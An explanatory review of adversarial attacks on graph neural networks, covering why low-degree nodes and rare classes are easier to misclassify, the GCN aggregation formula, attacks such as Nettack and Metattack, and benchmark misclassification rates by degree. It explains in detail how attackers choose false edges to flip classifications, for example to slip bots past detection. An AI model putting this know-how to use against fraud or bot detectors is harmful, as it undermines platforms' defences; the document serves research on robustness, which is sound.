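# Why low-degree nodes and rare classes are easier to attack in graph learning, and the defences designed for them

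## Graph neural networks, long tails and adversarial attacks

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data in the form of a network, such as people and their friendships, papers and their citations, or bank accounts and the payments between them. It classifies an item by combining the item's own data with the data of the items around it. Engineers use GNNs for tasks such as recommendation, fraud detection and drug discovery, and *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) calls them the default model for data with relational structure. Because a GNN relies on an item's neighbours, someone who adds or removes a few connections can change its answer about the item, sometimes without touching the item itself.

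A social platform may have to decide whether a person or a bot runs a new account with a thin profile and two contacts. In a graph, the account is a node, each link to a contact is an edge, and the profile details, turned into a list of numbers, are the node's features. The node's degree is its number of edges, here 2. Accounts with so few links are common. *A Gap in the Community-Size Distribution of a Large-Scale Social Networking Site* found that 23% of the roughly 360,000 members of one site had a single link, and half had fewer than five. Most of those with a single link were newcomers connected only to whoever had invited them.

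Attackers succeed more often against nodes with few edges. A platform may also have very few known bots to learn from, which is a separate problem with its own causes.

### How a graph convolutional network classifies a node

Suppose the platform's staff have checked and labelled some accounts by hand, but have only profiles and contacts for the rest. Semi-supervised node classification predicts the missing labels from the known ones, using the whole graph. In the usual version, training uses the features and edges of all nodes, including the unlabelled ones.

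Most attack studies start from the graph convolutional network (GCN). Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, built it from layers that all follow one rule:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,\tilde{A}\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right)$$

$H^{(l)}$ is a table with one row of numbers per node, initially the raw features. $\tilde{A}$ records which nodes share an edge (1 for yes, 0 for no) and includes an edge from every node to itself, called a self-loop, so that the layer also uses the node's own features. $\tilde{D}$ holds the node degrees, counting self-loops. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, typically one that replaces negative numbers with zero.

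For a single node $v$ the rule comes down to a weighted sum over the node and its neighbours, a step known as aggregation. Each neighbour $u$ enters the sum with weight

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_v+1)(d_u+1)}}$$

where $d$ is the degree without the self-loop. Say the friend has 11 contacts and the colleague has 2. The new account's own features then get a weight of 1/√(3×3), or one third. The colleague's also get one third, and the friend's get 1/√(3×12), or one sixth. So a GCN discounts well-connected neighbours. (The weights need not add up to one, although people usually call the operation averaging.) Nothing in the formula depends on whether an edge is genuine.

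Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers. After one layer, a node's row reflects its neighbours, and after two, it also reflects its neighbours' neighbours, so accounts that the newcomer has never contacted can affect its label. The second layer outputs a probability for each class. Training adjusts the weights so that the labelled nodes get high probabilities for their correct classes. Other GNNs aggregate differently, for instance by learning from the features how much each neighbour should count.

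Averaging over neighbours helps when neighbours mostly belong to the same class, a tendency called homophily. For example, a paper on neural networks mostly cites other papers on neural networks. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2022) say in *LTE4G*, a method for uneven graphs, that most real-world graphs are homophilous. In a heterophilous graph, edges tend to join nodes of different classes, as when fraudsters deal mainly with honest customers.

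### Two long tails

"Long tail" has two meanings in this literature. It can refer to node degree, where a few nodes have very many edges and the tail is the majority that have few. It can also refer to classes, where a few classes hold most of the nodes, or most of the labelled nodes, and the tail is the remaining small classes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* (2025) lists the two as separate problems, node degree imbalance and node class imbalance.

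Failures on low-degree nodes are easier to notice than failures on rare classes. Low-degree nodes usually make up most of the graph, so a model that does badly on them has poor overall accuracy, while a model that misclassifies every member of a class containing 1% of the nodes can still reach 99% accuracy.

Three citation networks, Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, appear in a large share of the experiments. Each node is a paper, and each edge is a citation, which researchers treat as running both ways. A node's features record the words in the paper, and its class is the paper's research topic. The sizes below come from Kipf and Welling, the degrees from *Fast online node labeling with graph subsampling* (2025), and the class sizes from *GraphSR* (2023), a method for enlarging small classes. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest.

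| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,708 | 3,327 | 19,717 |
| Edges | 5,429 | 4,732 | 44,338 |
| Classes | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Average degree | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| Median degree | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Highest degree | 168 | 99 | 171 |
| Largest class | 818 | 701 | 7,875 |
| Smallest class | 180 | 264 | 4,103 |
| Imbalance ratio | 4.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |

The degree figures for Cora and Citeseer cover only the largest connected component of each graph (2,485 and 2,110 papers), which attack studies often keep. This makes Citeseer look better connected than it is. The counts in *IceBerg* (2025) give an average degree of about 2.7 for the whole Citeseer graph.

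Half the papers in Cora have three edges or fewer, and half of those in Citeseer and Pubmed have at most two. The cut-off for "low" degree is a convention. Yun and colleagues set it at 5, as do Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Mitigating the Structural Bias in Graph Adversarial Defenses*. *Subgraph Federated Learning for Local Generalization* (2025) uses 3, because a higher cut-off leaves too few high-degree nodes in large classes on Cora. Low-degree nodes are not a majority in every graph. In ogbn-arxiv, a citation graph with 169,343 papers, the median degree is 6, so a cut-off of 5 includes at most half of the nodes.

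The three small datasets have only mild class imbalance, and the usual training set doesn't reflect even that, since it takes 20 labelled papers from every class, whatever its size. Researchers who want rare classes therefore have to create them artificially. In its main experiment, *GraphSR* leaves each minority class with 6 labelled nodes. Yun and colleagues give large classes 20 labels and small ones 2, or 1 in the harshest setting, and report the ratios of small to large as 10% and 5%. The other papers in these "rare" classes stay in the graph without labels, so the classes are short of labels rather than nodes.

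Yun and colleagues also test on a version of Cora with a class imbalance of 100 to 1, made by deleting low-degree nodes from the small classes. This leaves fewer nodes that are both low-degree and in a rare class, so results on this version may be misleading about that overlap. Cora-Full, a larger citation graph with 70 classes, has a natural imbalance of 92 to 1.

The overlap between low-degree nodes and rare-class nodes varies. Yun and colleagues sorted nodes into four groups by class size (large or small) and degree (high or low), and found nodes in all four. A spammer with thousands of contacts has a high degree but belongs to a rare class. A new account has a low degree whoever runs it, and if it is a bot on a platform with few known bots, it also belongs to a rare class. Rare-class nodes also tend to have fewer neighbours of their own class, even when they have many edges.

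Bahi reports that researchers now consider the standard citation networks too small to tell good models from better ones. Attack research still uses them partly because attacks on larger graphs take so much computing time. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran seven attacks on ogbn-arxiv with a limit of 120 hours, and only three finished. Their benchmark also includes two heterophilous graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel. Squirrel has about 42 edges per node and Pubmed about two, so comparing homophilous with heterophilous datasets largely also means comparing sparse graphs with dense ones.

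### What an attacker changes, and how much

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's data that aims to produce a wrong answer. The classification margin measures how far a node is from one. It is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class:

$$M_v = g(v)_y - \max_{c \neq y} g(v)_c$$

where $g(v)_c$ is the score that node $v$ gets for class $c$, and $y$ is its correct class. If a person runs the new account, and the model gives "person" 0.55 and "bot" 0.45, the margin is 0.10. An attack succeeds when it pushes the margin below zero.

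The margin can be negative before any attack, meaning that the model already misclassifies the node. These errors are more common among low-degree nodes. To exclude them, Ngo and colleagues attack only nodes that the model classifies correctly on the clean graph, then report the misclassification rate, the share of attacked nodes that the model misclassifies after the attack. A subtler problem is that changing the graph can change a node's correct label. If forty bots befriend the new account and it befriends them back, "bot" may be the right label, in which case a model that switches to it is correct.

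Attackers can add or remove edges, edit features, or corrupt the labels that the model trains on. They can also add new nodes with their own edges, which Fang and colleagues describe as more practical and realistic. On a social platform, for example, anybody can open an account. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) distinguishes direct attacks, which alter the target node's own edges or features, from influencer attacks, which work through other nodes. Its example is a fraudster who hijacks some accounts to change how the model classifies an account he doesn't control.

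Attacks also differ in when they change the graph. An evasion attack changes it after training but before the model makes predictions, while a poisoning attack changes it before training. Zügner and colleagues argue that poisoning suits this kind of task better because the nodes to be classified are already part of the training graph. The effect of poisoning is harder to measure, though, because retraining alone may change the predictions for a few nodes with thin margins.

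Attackers rarely need access to the real model. Ngo and colleagues assume an attacker who can see the training data and labels but not the model, and who trains a surrogate model to plan the changes. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows which defence is in place and designs the changes to get past it.

Every study limits the attacker to a budget, a maximum number of changes. Ngo and colleagues use fixed budgets of one to five. Zügner and colleagues set the budget at the target's degree plus two, reasoning that high-degree nodes are harder to attack. This allows four changes to the new account, enough to replace both real contacts with false ones, and 102 changes to a node with 100 edges. With a fixed budget of one, the attacker can change half of the new account's contacts but only 1% of the larger node's. Fixed budgets therefore show how much easier it is to overturn a small neighbourhood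 with the same number of changes. Scaling the budget to degree removes much of that difference, so two studies may reach different conclusions about degree only because they set their budgets differently.

Changes within a small budget can still be noticeable, so Zügner and colleagues also reject any change that would detectably shift the graph's degree distribution. They also reject any added feature that fits poorly with the node's existing features, such as, when the node is a paper, a word that never appears alongside the paper's other words.

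Nettack, introduced by Zügner and colleagues in 2018, is one of two early attacks that recur throughout the literature. It targets a single chosen node. At each step, it makes the edge or feature change that most raises the score of the strongest wrong class relative to the node's original class, and it stops when its budget of changes runs out. It computes these scores on a GCN without the nonlinear step.

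*Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) introduces Metattack, a poisoning attack on the whole graph that searches for the edge changes that most increase a model's overall error after training. It treats the graph as a hyperparameter and backpropagates through the entire training run to calculate how each possible edge change would affect the final loss. It then makes the most damaging changes one at a time.

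Metattack has a single budget for the whole graph. Fang and colleagues, for example, use it to inject false links at a rate of 25%. The budget does not set how many of those links land near any particular node, so accuracy on low-degree nodes under Metattack combines how often the attack affects them with how much damage each change does.

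## How one false edge can outweigh a small neighbourhood

When a GNN averages over a node's neighbours, each neighbour's share of the result depends on how many others there are. In the simplest version, a node's new value is the plain average of its own value and its neighbours' values, so a node of degree $d$ averages $d+1$ numbers. Call their mean $m$. If an attacker connects the node to another node with value $x$, the average runs over $d+2$ numbers and becomes

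$$m' = \frac{(d+1)\,m + x}{d+2}$$

Subtracting the old mean gives the shift from the new edge:

$$m' - m = \frac{x - m}{d+2}$$

The attacker chooses $x$ by choosing the false neighbour, but the denominator depends only on the target's degree. For the same starting mean, a given false neighbour moves a node with one real neighbour about seven times as far as a node with 20.

### Counting the edges an attacker needs

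Suppose a positive score means "person" and a negative score means "bot". Every genuine input, including the node's own, scores +1, and the attacker can attach nodes that score −3. A node with one contact starts with an average of 1. One false edge lowers the average to (1 + 1 − 3)/3, or −1/3, so the model classifies the node as a bot. The same edge lowers the average of a node with 20 contacts from 1 to only 0.82. Seven false edges bring that node's average to zero, and an eighth makes the model classify it as a bot.

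In this example, $k$ false edges flip a node when $3k$ is greater than $d+1$.

| Degree | Shift from the first false edge | False edges needed | False share of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.33 | 1 | 33% |
| 2 | −1.00 | 2 | 40% |
| 5 | −0.57 | 3 | 33% |
| 20 | −0.18 | 8 | 28% |
| 100 | −0.04 | 34 | 25% |

The number of false edges needed to push a node's average below zero grows roughly in proportion to its degree, while the share of false edges needed stays fairly steady. An average of +1s and −3s falls below zero once more than a quarter of the inputs are −3, however many inputs there are. The required share is somewhat higher for small neighbourhoods only because edges must be added whole.

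So low-degree nodes are weak against a fixed number of changes, and not especially weak against a fixed proportion. An attacker with five edges can flip every node up to degree 13 in this example. With a budget of the target's degree plus two, the attacker can flip every node in the graph. On Cora, where Ngo and colleagues allowed one to five changes, average misclassification was nearly 0.9 at degree 1 and negligible at degrees 14 and 15. (The close match with 13 is luck, since the −3 is arbitrary.)

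This result depends on the false neighbours scoring −3. If they scored −1, as far from zero as the genuine ones, the attacker would need three edges at degree 1 and 22 at degree 20. A few edges are enough because the attacker can search the whole graph for a node with extreme values.

In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a two-layer GCN and tried every possible single-edge change at every node. Adding one edge could change the predicted class of 79.57% of the nodes in Cora and 84.66% of those in Citeseer. Many of these nodes had more than one neighbour. One Cora node's prediction changed even though the node had 12 edges and every node within two steps shared its class. Chen and colleagues attribute this vulnerability to the GCN's weighted mean, which has the lowest possible breakdown point, meaning that one sufficiently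 extreme input can move it any distance.

### GCN weights and the false neighbour's degree

A GCN discounts well-connected neighbours instead of weighting its inputs equally. A new edge raises the degree of both its endpoints by one, so the false neighbour enters with weight

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(d_v+2)(d_u+2)}}$$

where $d_v$ and $d_u$ are the degrees of the target and the false neighbour before the attack. The new edge also shrinks the existing weights. The node's own features go from $1/(d_v+1)$ to $1/(d_v+2)$, and every genuine neighbour loses a little.

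Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, use this weight to argue that, for a one-layer GCN on a homophilous graph, low-degree targets are easier to attack and low-degree false neighbours do more harm. A high-degree target is safer because it has more genuine neighbours to outweigh the false one. The paper's intuitive explanation, that each neighbour of a high-degree node gets only a small weight, is incomplete, because the factor $1/\sqrt{d_v+2}$ shrinks every neighbour's contribution equally and so can't change which side outweighs the other. The proof does account for the number of genuine neighbours. Their combined contribution grows roughly with the square root of the target's degree, while the false neighbour's shrinks by about the same factor, so the ratio between the two grows in proportion to degree, as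 it does under plain averaging.

The false neighbour's own degree doesn't cancel in this way. Suppose the new account has a friend with 11 contacts and a colleague with 2, and all three score +1. After one false edge, the account's own features have a weight of 0.25, the colleague's 0.29 and the friend's 0.14, for a total of 0.68. If the false neighbour had one contact before the attack, its weight is 0.29. With a score of −3 it contributes −0.87, which flips the new account's prediction. If it had 98 contacts instead, its weight would be 0.05 and its contribution −0.15, so the prediction would hold. In this example, the prediction flips only if the false neighbour had at most two contacts before the attack.

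The weights are meant to keep hubs, the few nodes with very many edges, from dominating their neighbours. Hussain, Helic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Structack* that the same discount leaves a GCN more open to attack from low-degree nodes. They put the influence of one node's features on a neighbour at the order of $(d_u d_v)^{-1/2}$, and note that other ways of normalising by degree could favour other attack strategies.

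A second layer weakens the effect, because the target also receives what the false neighbour has gathered from its own contacts, and a node with many contacts has gathered more. Suppose those contacts all score −3 too and have four edges each. In a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear step, the total push on the new account is −0.65 if the false neighbour had one contact and −0.69 if it had 98, so low degree no longer gives the false neighbour an advantage. The advantage remains when the false neighbour's features are more extreme than those of its surroundings, which is probably common among the nodes that attackers pick. Averaging also moderates a node's features less when it has few contacts, so a search for the most extreme node in the graph will tend to find one with a small neighbourhood.

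### Which nodes attackers connect to

In *GUARD*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) counted how often attack algorithms chose each node as a false neighbour. They ran three attacks that rank edges by gradient, meaning how fast the model's loss would rise if the edge were added. They targeted test nodes in Cora and PubMed, and allowed as many edge changes per target as the target had neighbours. The 50 most frequently chosen nodes accounted for nearly 90% of the choices on Cora and about 80% on PubMed, although 50 nodes are only 2% of the Cora graph they used and 0.25% of PubMed.

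Most of the popular nodes had a degree of 2 or less. This is more informative for Cora, where 36% of all nodes have a degree that low, than for PubMed, where 63% do.

Li and colleagues derive both patterns from the gradient. For a one-layer GCN, the best false neighbour $v$ for a given target is the one that maximises

$$\frac{\sum_c Z_{v,c}W_{v,c} - W_{v,y}}{\sqrt{d_v}}$$

where $W_{v,c}$ is the raw score that $v$'s features give to class $c$, $Z_{v,c}$ is the model's probability that $v$ belongs to that class, and $y$ is the target's class. The numerator measures how strongly $v$'s features point away from the target's class, and the denominator favours low degree. The same nodes win for different targets because GCNs tend to be overconfident: they give one class a high score and all the others about the same low one. A node that looks emphatically like one class is therefore almost equally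 harmful to targets from any other.

Low degree alone doesn't identify these nodes. As a baseline, Li and colleagues cut each target's links to the 500 lowest-degree nodes in the graph. Against one attack on Cora, this raised a GCN's accuracy on the targets from 13.8% to 38.7%. On PubMed, accuracy stayed at 4.0%. PubMed has more than 12,000 nodes with a degree of 2 or less, so the cut probably missed most of the nodes that mattered.

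Fang, Yang and colleagues found the same preference with a different attack. It scores each possible false neighbour by its dissimilarity to the target, divided by the square root of the neighbour's degree, and shortlists the highest scorers. From these it picks the edges that most reduce the probability of the correct class. The nodes it chose had an average degree of 1.66 on Cora, 1.60 on Citeseer and 1.15 on Pubmed, less than half the average for each graph. Because the shortlist already favours low-degree nodes, these figures show that such nodes work well, but not that an unrestricted search would choose them. Almost none of the chosen nodes came from the target's own class. On Cora, only 31% came from the runner-up class, which the model ranked second before the attack, so an attacker doesn't have to push a node towards that class.

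Hussain and colleagues tested the effect of degree most directly, because their attack doesn't use features or labels. They sorted the nodes of five graphs into ten equal groups by degree, chose two groups, and added edges between random pairs of nodes from them until the graph had 5% more edges. Then they trained a GCN on the altered graph. Edges between two low-degree groups did the most damage, and those between two high-degree groups did the least.

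Low degree matters in two ways in this experiment, because each node joined by a new edge is both a target and a false neighbour. On Cora, 5% is 253 edges and each group has about 248 nodes, so each node in the two groups gains about one edge on average. That doubles the neighbourhood of a node with one neighbour and barely changes that of a hub. The result therefore supports the overall account of why small neighbourhoods are vulnerable, rather than the GCN discount in particular.

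Hussain and colleagues used this finding to design an attack that links low-degree nodes that are also far apart or in weakly connected communities. One version cut accuracy on Polblogs, a network of political blogs, from 94.66% to 75.65%, while the same number of random edges cut it to 83.57%. The difference was smaller on Cora, where accuracy was 78.51% under the attack and 80.56% with random edges. On Citeseer the attack left accuracy at 71.89%, practically the same as on the clean graph, so targeting low-degree nodes without knowing their features doesn't always do much damage.

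Results from other studies are less uniform. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023), adaptive attacks on the whole graph tended to use nodes of below-average degree, while those on single targets used higher-degree nodes, possibly because of how the researchers chose the targets. The best false neighbour also depends on the model under attack. Against one defence, which keeps only the dominant patterns in the graph, the attacks linked very high-degree nodes, since hubs largely determine those patterns.

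*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports that edges added by Metattack and Nettack generally have higher centrality than genuine edges, especially betweenness, which counts how many shortest paths run through a node or edge. This conflicts less with the other results than it seems to, because an edge that joins two distant parts of a graph becomes a shortcut and gains high betweenness, even if both its endpoints had few neighbours.

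Attacks on features can reverse the pattern. In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) work out how to distribute a limited amount of feature change across a graph to disturb a GCN's output the most. For a GCN without its nonlinear steps, each node's share should be proportional to the square root of its degree, counting the self-loop, so high-degree nodes receive the most. A hub's influence on any one neighbour is small, roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$, but it has $d$ neighbours, so its total influence grows with $\sqrt{d}$. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (2021) similarly notes that some models that classify whole graphs are vulnerable to changes at low-degree nodes, but that a change at a high-degree node reaches more of the graph. An attacker who wants one particular node to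 fail has different priorities from one who wants to spoil as many predictions as possible.

### Deleting edges and attacking through a neighbour

Removing a genuine neighbour with value $x_w$ shifts a plain average by $(m - x_w)/d$. In the example where all the genuine inputs score +1, this shift is zero, so deletion achieves nothing even if it removes every neighbour. Deletion works only when the removed neighbours were offsetting lower scores among the other inputs. For example, suppose a person's profile looks like a bot's and scores −1, but both contacts score +1. The average is 1/3. Deleting one contact brings it to zero, and deleting both brings it to −1. Adding a single neighbour with a score of −3 would flip the account in one step.

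Deleting an edge can only change the balance among values already in the neighbourhood, while adding one can bring in a value from any node in the graph. In the exhaustive test by Chen and colleagues, deleting one edge changed the prediction for 14.26% of the nodes in Cora and 13.77% in Citeseer. Letting the attacker choose between adding and deleting changed the prediction for no more nodes than adding alone.

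Li and colleagues note that deleting edges can also do only limited harm. If an attacker removes all of a node's edges, the GCN can still classify it with reasonable accuracy from its own features. That accuracy is perhaps a little lower than that of a model built to use only a node's own features, since the GCN's weights were fitted to averaged features. Deletion is often impractical too. For example, customers of an online shop can buy more items, but they can't erase their purchase history.

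Influencer attacks go through the target's neighbours instead. With two layers of plain averaging, a false node attached to a neighbour $a$ first shifts $a$'s average, and the target then takes a share of that shift:

$$\frac{x - m_a}{(d_v+1)(d_a+2)}$$

To flip the new account through its colleague, who has two contacts, the attacker has to connect the colleague to ten nodes that score −3. Going through the friend with 11 contacts takes 37 such nodes. One direct edge to the new account is enough if the false neighbour has five contacts of its own that also score −3. Low-degree targets are also more exposed to the indirect route. If the colleague were the new account's only contact, four false nodes would be enough.

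Hussain and colleagues explain that in a GCN, influence passing through an intermediate node is divided by that node's degree, so hubs dilute it. In *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) prove for a simplified two-layer model that changes to the target's own edges raise the loss more than changes further away. In experiments with Nettack, Zügner and colleagues also needed more changes for influencer attacks, which alter other nodes instead of the target, than for direct attacks. A direct attack still did significant damage when the attacker could see only 10% of the graph, while an influencer attack needed 75%.

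Zhu and colleagues also show that, under their simplified model, a change to a homophilous graph hurts the target only if it adds an edge to a node of a different class or removes one to a node of the same class. In a heterophilous graph, the same rule holds if the target's degree is at most the number of classes minus two. The rule reverses, so that adding a same-class neighbour does the harm, if both endpoints have high enough degrees and the target has few neighbours of its own class. With five classes and a target of degree 10, this can happen once the other node has a degree of 7 or more. The reversal occurs because a model trained on nodes with mostly different-class neighbours treats a same-class neighbour as evidence for the wrong class. A low-degree node's own features, however, make up so much of the average that a different-class neighbour still does more harm.

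The damage also depends on the weight given to a node's own features, since no false edge can alter them. Under plain averaging, a node with one neighbour gives its own features half the weight, and a single false edge cuts this to a third. Zhu and colleagues prove that giving these features a fixed weight larger than under plain averaging makes the attack's effect strictly smaller, as long as neighbours belong to the same class more often than they would by chance.

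### Thin margins before any attack

So far, every genuine input has scored a comfortable +1. If the inputs average $m$ instead, and the false neighbours score $-a$, the attacker needs more than

$$\frac{(d+1)\,m}{a}$$

false edges. A node with 20 contacts and an average of only 0.1 flips after one edge that scores −3, just as a node with one contact and an average of 1 does. A small neighbourhood and a thin starting margin are therefore separate weaknesses, and low-degree nodes often have both.

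Even on clean data, Fang and colleagues found lower accuracy on low-degree nodes than on high-degree ones in Cora and Citeseer. The gap was similar or larger in models with defences against attack. *Mitigating Degree Bias in Graph Representation Learning with Learnable Structural Augmentation* (2025) reports the same gap on two product networks, Photo and Computers, for a graph transformer, a type of model that can also draw on distant nodes.

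The simplest explanation is that small averages are noisy, even without an attack. Suppose that the inputs are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of +1 and a standard deviation of 2. At a node with one contact, the average of two inputs has a standard deviation of 1.41 and falls below zero 24% of the time. At a node with 20 contacts, the average of 21 inputs has a standard deviation of 0.44 and falls below zero 1% of the time.

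Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, turn this into a theorem. They hold the graph and the labels fixed and treat each node's features as a random draw from its class. Let $c$ be a test node's correct class, $c'$ any other class, and $Z_c$ and $Z_{c'}$ the raw scores that the model gives them. If the correct class scores higher on average, the probability that $c'$ nevertheless beats it is at most

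$$\frac{1}{1+R}, \qquad R = \frac{\left(\mathbb{E}[Z_{c'} - Z_c]\right)^2}{\mathrm{Var}[Z_{c'} - Z_c]}$$

$R$ is the square of the average margin over that rival, divided by the variance of the margin. It is large when a node usually lies far from the boundary between the two classes and its position varies little. The probability of error is at most 20% when $R$ is 4 and at most 1% when $R$ is 99.

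The cap can be well above the true error rate. In the bell-curve example, the node with one contact has an $R$ of 0.5, which gives a cap of 67%, but its true error rate is 24%. A low $R$ allows frequent errors but doesn't guarantee them. Subramonian and colleagues say a matching lower limit would require further assumptions.

To connect $R$ with degree, they prove a lower bound on $R$ with two main components. One is the diversity of the neighbourhood, measured by the probability that two random walks starting at the node end in the same place. For one-step walks, this collision probability is 1 at a node with a single contact and 1/20 at a node with 20. A lower probability means that the model averages over more independent sources, which raises the guaranteed $R$. The bound uses the sum of the collision probabilities for walks of every length from zero to the number of layers. The walk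 of length zero always contributes 1, so in a two-layer model the sum lies between 1 and 3, and diversity can change the guaranteed $R$ by a factor of three at most.

The other factor is how consistently the surrounding nodes look like the correct class, and it has no such limit. It depends largely on local homophily, the share of a node's neighbours that belong to its class. It also depends on whether any of those neighbours were in the training set, because the model tends to classify training nodes correctly by a wide margin. A node with many edges is more likely to have a training node nearby. Two nodes of equal degree can therefore have very different margins, and a node with two neighbours of its own class may be safer than one with ten neighbours of mixed classes.

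How low-degree nodes are disadvantaged depends on the averaging rule. Under plain averaging, low-degree and high-degree nodes with similar homophily have the same average position, but low-degree nodes are more spread out, so more of them land on the wrong side of the boundary. Under GCN weights, a node's scores grow roughly with the square root of its degree, so low-degree nodes lie closer to the boundary and are usually less spread out. This scaling leaves $R$ nearly unchanged because distance and spread grow together.

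In a GCN, the smaller raw margin at a low-degree node therefore partly reflects the degree effect already described for false edges. The margin grows with the square root of degree, and the push from a false edge shrinks by the same factor, so the number of false edges needed to change the prediction is still proportional to degree. A margin that is small even for the node's degree, because its few neighbours are noisy or mixed, is a separate weakness.

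GCN weights also slow learning on low-degree nodes. Subramonian and colleagues prove that the maximum change in a node's loss from a single training step is smaller at low degree, and in their experiments the loss on low-degree nodes fell more slowly. Plain averaging imposes no such limit. With enough training, both kinds of model reached nearly the highest possible accuracy on the training nodes, so slow learning matters mainly when training stops early.

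Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 38 papers on the subject and found 11 proposed explanations, many of them not rigorously tested. The most popular, in 21 papers, was that small neighbourhoods hold too little information or too much noise, and the theory supports it. Some of the others contradict each other. For example, three papers say that high-degree nodes cluster more tightly around the centre of their class, while another says that they vary more. High-degree nodes do vary more in absolute terms under GCN weights, but their distance from the boundary grows by the same factor, so Subramonian and colleagues reject this as a cause of the gap. They also question the idea that GNNs cannot tell nodes of different degrees apart.

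The theorem covers only clean error. It treats features as random and the graph as given, whereas an attacker picks an edge because it is harmful. Nodes with a low $R$ are more likely to have thin margins, and thin margins take fewer edges to overturn, but Subramonian and colleagues don't prove that last step, which is an inference from the averaging formula. Their lower limits on $R$ also assume a model without nonlinear steps, and the link between degree and diversity beyond the first step is based on measurements from eight real networks.

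In the two heterophilous graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel, high-degree nodes had no consistent advantage on clean data. Their neighbours were no more uniform in class than those of low-degree nodes, so having more of them didn't widen the margin. One false edge still makes up a larger share of a small neighbourhood than of a large one.

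## Attack success by node degree

If small neighbourhoods dilute the effect of a false edge less than large ones, an attacker who can change only a few edges should succeed mainly against low-degree nodes. Ngo and colleagues provide the most detailed test of this. They built their benchmark because earlier studies had used different targets, data splits and model settings, which made the results hard to compare.

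They trained each model on 10% of the nodes, tuned it on another 10% and attacked nodes from the remaining 80%. They tuned every model on the clean graph, as an engineer would before deploying it, and ran each experiment three times on each of five random splits. The benchmark took 453,461 training runs. Its undefended models are the GCN and three other GNNs (GraphSAGE, GIN and PNA) that combine neighbours in different ways.

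Each run had 50 target nodes, attacked one at a time. Ten had the highest degrees in the test set, ten had the lowest degrees, ten had the widest classification margins, ten had the narrowest margins, and ten were chosen at random. The model classified all 50 correctly on the clean graph.

The table gives misclassification rates for evasion attacks, averaged over the four undefended models and three of the strongest attacks. The attacks are Nettack, FGA (which picks edges by their gradient) and PR-BCD (which searches random blocks of possible edges to handle large graphs). The second number in each cell is the standard deviation.

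| Degree | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 ± 0.13 | 0.84 ± 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.84 ± 0.15 | 0.83 ± 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.79 ± 0.12 | 0.71 ± 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.65 ± 0.20 | 0.60 ± 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.61 ± 0.16 | 0.47 ± 0.15 |
| 6 | 0.58 ± 0.19 | 0.51 ± 0.11 |
| 7 | 0.50 ± 0.28 | 0.31 ± 0.14 |
| 8 | 0.50 ± 0.14 | 0.26 ± 0.18 |
| 9 | 0.29 ± 0.27 | 0.12 ± 0.14 |
| 10 | 0.31 ± 0.29 | 0.35 ± 0.30 |
| 11 | 0.42 ± 0.47 | 0.19 ± 0.30 |
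| 12 | 0.47 ± 0.41 | 0.19 ± 0.21 |
| 13 | 0.33 ± 0.44 | 0.08 ± 0.29 |
| 14 | 0.06 ± 0.16 | 0.00 ± 0.00 |
| 15 | 0.18 ± 0.24 | 0.01 ± 0.04 |

On Cora, the attack success rate falls from 0.88 at degree 1 to 0.61 at degree 5 and 0.06 at degree 14. The decline on Citeseer is steeper. Neither decline is smooth. On Cora, the rate climbs from 0.29 at degree 9 to 0.47 at degree 12 before dropping again. Ngo and colleagues suggest that local structure and model bias interact with degree, but chance alone may explain the bumps. At degrees 11 to 13 on Cora, the standard deviation is between 0.41 and 0.47, close to the maximum possible for a rate between 0 and 1. These results probably rest on very few nodes, because a node with 11 edges is neither among the ten best connected nor among the ten worst, so it enters the sample only at random or because of its margin.

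Ngo and colleagues don't state a budget for these figures, and the rates look too high for a single edge. With one edge, Nettack caused 22% to 30% of the Cora targets to be misclassified, depending on the model. If degree-1 nodes were misclassified 88% of the time at that budget, the ten lowest-degree targets would contribute about 18 percentage points, and the ten with the narrowest margins could add as many as 20 more. With five edges, the misclassification rate was 64% to 69%. The table therefore probably reflects a budget near five, or an average over several budgets.

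In the poisoning experiments on the three citation networks, average misclassification rates for the highest-degree targets were only 0.05 to 0.28, even without a defence.

The difference was larger still when the attacker edited features instead of edges, with attacks succeeding against 94.85% of low-degree targets and 11.92% of high-degree ones. Dilution can also explain this, at least when the attacker edits the target's own features. Under plain averaging, those features contribute half of the result at a node with one neighbour, but about 1% at a node with 100. Mafi and colleagues' advice to concentrate feature changes on hubs still holds for an attacker who wants to disturb the whole graph.

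### How the choice of targets changes the result

Many studies choose their target nodes the way Zügner and colleagues did. They picked 40 correctly classified nodes: the ten with the widest classification margins, the ten with the narrowest, and 20 at random. In a graph where half the nodes have three edges or fewer, this method rarely selects a high-degree node.

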